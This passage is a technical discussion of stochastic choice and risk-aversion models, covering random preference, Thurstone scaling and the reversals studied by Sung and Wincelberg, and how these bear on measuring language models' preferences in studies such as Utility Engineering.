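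This result supports random preference for people, but each person faced lotteries over only three payoffs. On a single set of three, any distribution of v is allowed. With four or more payoffs, the distributions for different sets of three have to be consistent with one another, and the experiment couldn't test that. The model also allowed lapses to become rarer as people gained experience. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation gains no such experience.

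### What 100 choices can reveal

Wilcox's *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* shows by simulation that individual fits can be very poor even when the model is right. The simulation uses the design of an experiment by Hey and Orme, in which each person makes 100 choices between lotteries over two sets of payoffs, and the task is to predict 50 more choices over a third set. The simulated people's parameters never changed.

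The true choice probabilities would have explained 60% to 70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safer lottery, but the probabilities estimated from 100 choices explained barely 10%. The share of safe choices in the first 100 predicted the differences between people better than the fitted model did, even when that model had generated the data.

Random preference fared especially badly. Wilcox needed a special family of distributions to keep the payoff sets consistent. On the third set, only the ratio of two random quantities mattered, so what the first 100 choices had revealed about their overall size was of no use there. A random-preference model could therefore lose a comparison on a small sample because it is harder to estimate. Simulations would reveal this problem, because the model would also lose on data sets it had generated.

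An experimenter can ask a language model the same 100 questions 40 times, which they can't do with a person. Compared with asking once, this cuts the standard errors of the choice probabilities by a factor of about six. The questions still need to vary, because 4,000 answers about the certain $40 and the gamble would give only one point on H.

### A good fit does not identify the noise

*Utility Engineering* reports that a single scale of utilities predicts language models' choices increasingly well as the models become more capable. It uses 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. For most of the experiments, the model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with the two outcomes in both orders. The fitted probability is

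P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and each outcome has its own mean μ and variance σ². This is Thurstone's model with uncorrelated impressions.

The measure of fit is accuracy on held-out choices, after rounding each probability to a preference for one outcome. The earlier 90/10 mixture of an ordering and its reverse would score perfectly on this measure. Scoring the probabilities themselves would be a harder test, but a good score still wouldn't favour fixed values over random preference, since Thurstone's model is itself a distribution over orderings. The fit does show that one ranking describes most of a capable model's majority choices. This finding is substantial because a model with no stable preferences would produce many cycles, whereas the larger models' sampled choices formed cycles less than 1% of the time.

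The way the study selects pairs also makes some possible failures of the single scale harder to detect. Querying all 124,750 pairs would take a lot of compute, so after a first round of random pairs, the procedure concentrates on outcomes with close fitted means and few comparisons so far. This is an efficient way to find a ranking, but the procedure will seldom test a pair that the scale places far apart, even if the model's choices between those two outcomes disagree with the scale.

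Some of the variation in the data may not be random. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option was labelled A, in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The study interprets "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns this pattern into a 50% share, and doing so made the fit to held-out choices much better. The interpretation is plausible, but the 50% then comes from the experimenter's use of two orders. GPT-4o gave the same letter every time, so the fitted variance reflects neither noise nor a random draw among preference orderings.

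### When the fitted model reverses who is more cautious

In an earlier example, a very cautious chooser took the certain $40 less often than a moderately cautious one with the same noise. This complicates estimation. With that noise, choosers with ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.9 both take the $40 about 60% of the time, so an analyst who saw a 60% share for this pair of options alone could not tell whether ρ was 0.3 or 0.9.

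Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, call a model *monotone* if raising a preference parameter always moves the choice probability in the same direction. They show that the random utility models economists usually apply to risk can sharply violate this condition, which makes parameters hard to identify and can bias estimates. Putting the randomness in the risk parameter avoids the problem, because shifting the distribution of ρ upwards can only increase the share of draws above ρ*.

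Scaling the noise to the payoff range, as Wilcox proposed, prevents these reversals when every lottery uses the same three payoffs, but Apesteguia and Ballester found that the reversals return when there are more than three payoffs.

In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) show that giving each chooser a separate noise level doesn't solve the problem either. In their example, Anne has ρ = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, and Bob has ρ = 0.3 and a noise variance of 1. Each chooses between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs that average to that sum. The table shows how often each takes the certain sum with the original payoffs and with every payoff tripled.

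| Certain sum against gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 against $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 against $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 against $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious at the original stakes, but the fitted model predicts that Bob is more cautious at triple stakes. Tripling the payoffs multiplies every utility gap by 3^(1 − ρ), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. Bob's gap grows faster, so at high enough stakes it exceeds Anne's whatever the noise levels. In the first row, doubling the payoffs is enough. An analyst who had data only from the tripled gambles could conclude that Bob is the more cautious of the two.

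Sung and Wincelberg prove that the reversals occur for any shape of noise, even when the noise varies smoothly from menu to menu. The utility function causes them. If A is more risk-averse than B, reversals are unavoidable when the ratio u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) grows without limit, where u″ measures how sharply utility bends. For Anne and Bob the ratio is 0.375 × √x, which also grows without limit. Sung and Wincelberg recommend families of utility functions that keep the ratio bounded, such as those formed by mixing the same two functions in different proportions.

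Random preference has a different difficulty with these gambles. Each has the same average payoff as the certain sum, so ρ* is always zero and the predicted share is the same in every row and at every stake. If all of Anne's orderings are risk-averse, she never gambles except by lapse. Sung and Wincelberg leave random preference aside for this reason, but the prediction is useful to an experimenter because a share that rises with the stakes, as in the table, would count against random preference over ρ.

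The utility function that Buchanan and Foster fitted to language models doesn't necessarily produce this kind of reversal. For two portfolios with the same expected return, the utility gap is β times the difference in variance, so with equal noise a model with a higher β always chooses the safer portfolio more often. But they also estimated a separate noise factor κ for each model, and the log-odds of choosing the safer portfolio depend on κ × β. A model with half the β and four times the κ of another would choose the safer portfolio more often, but would rank as less risk-averse by β.
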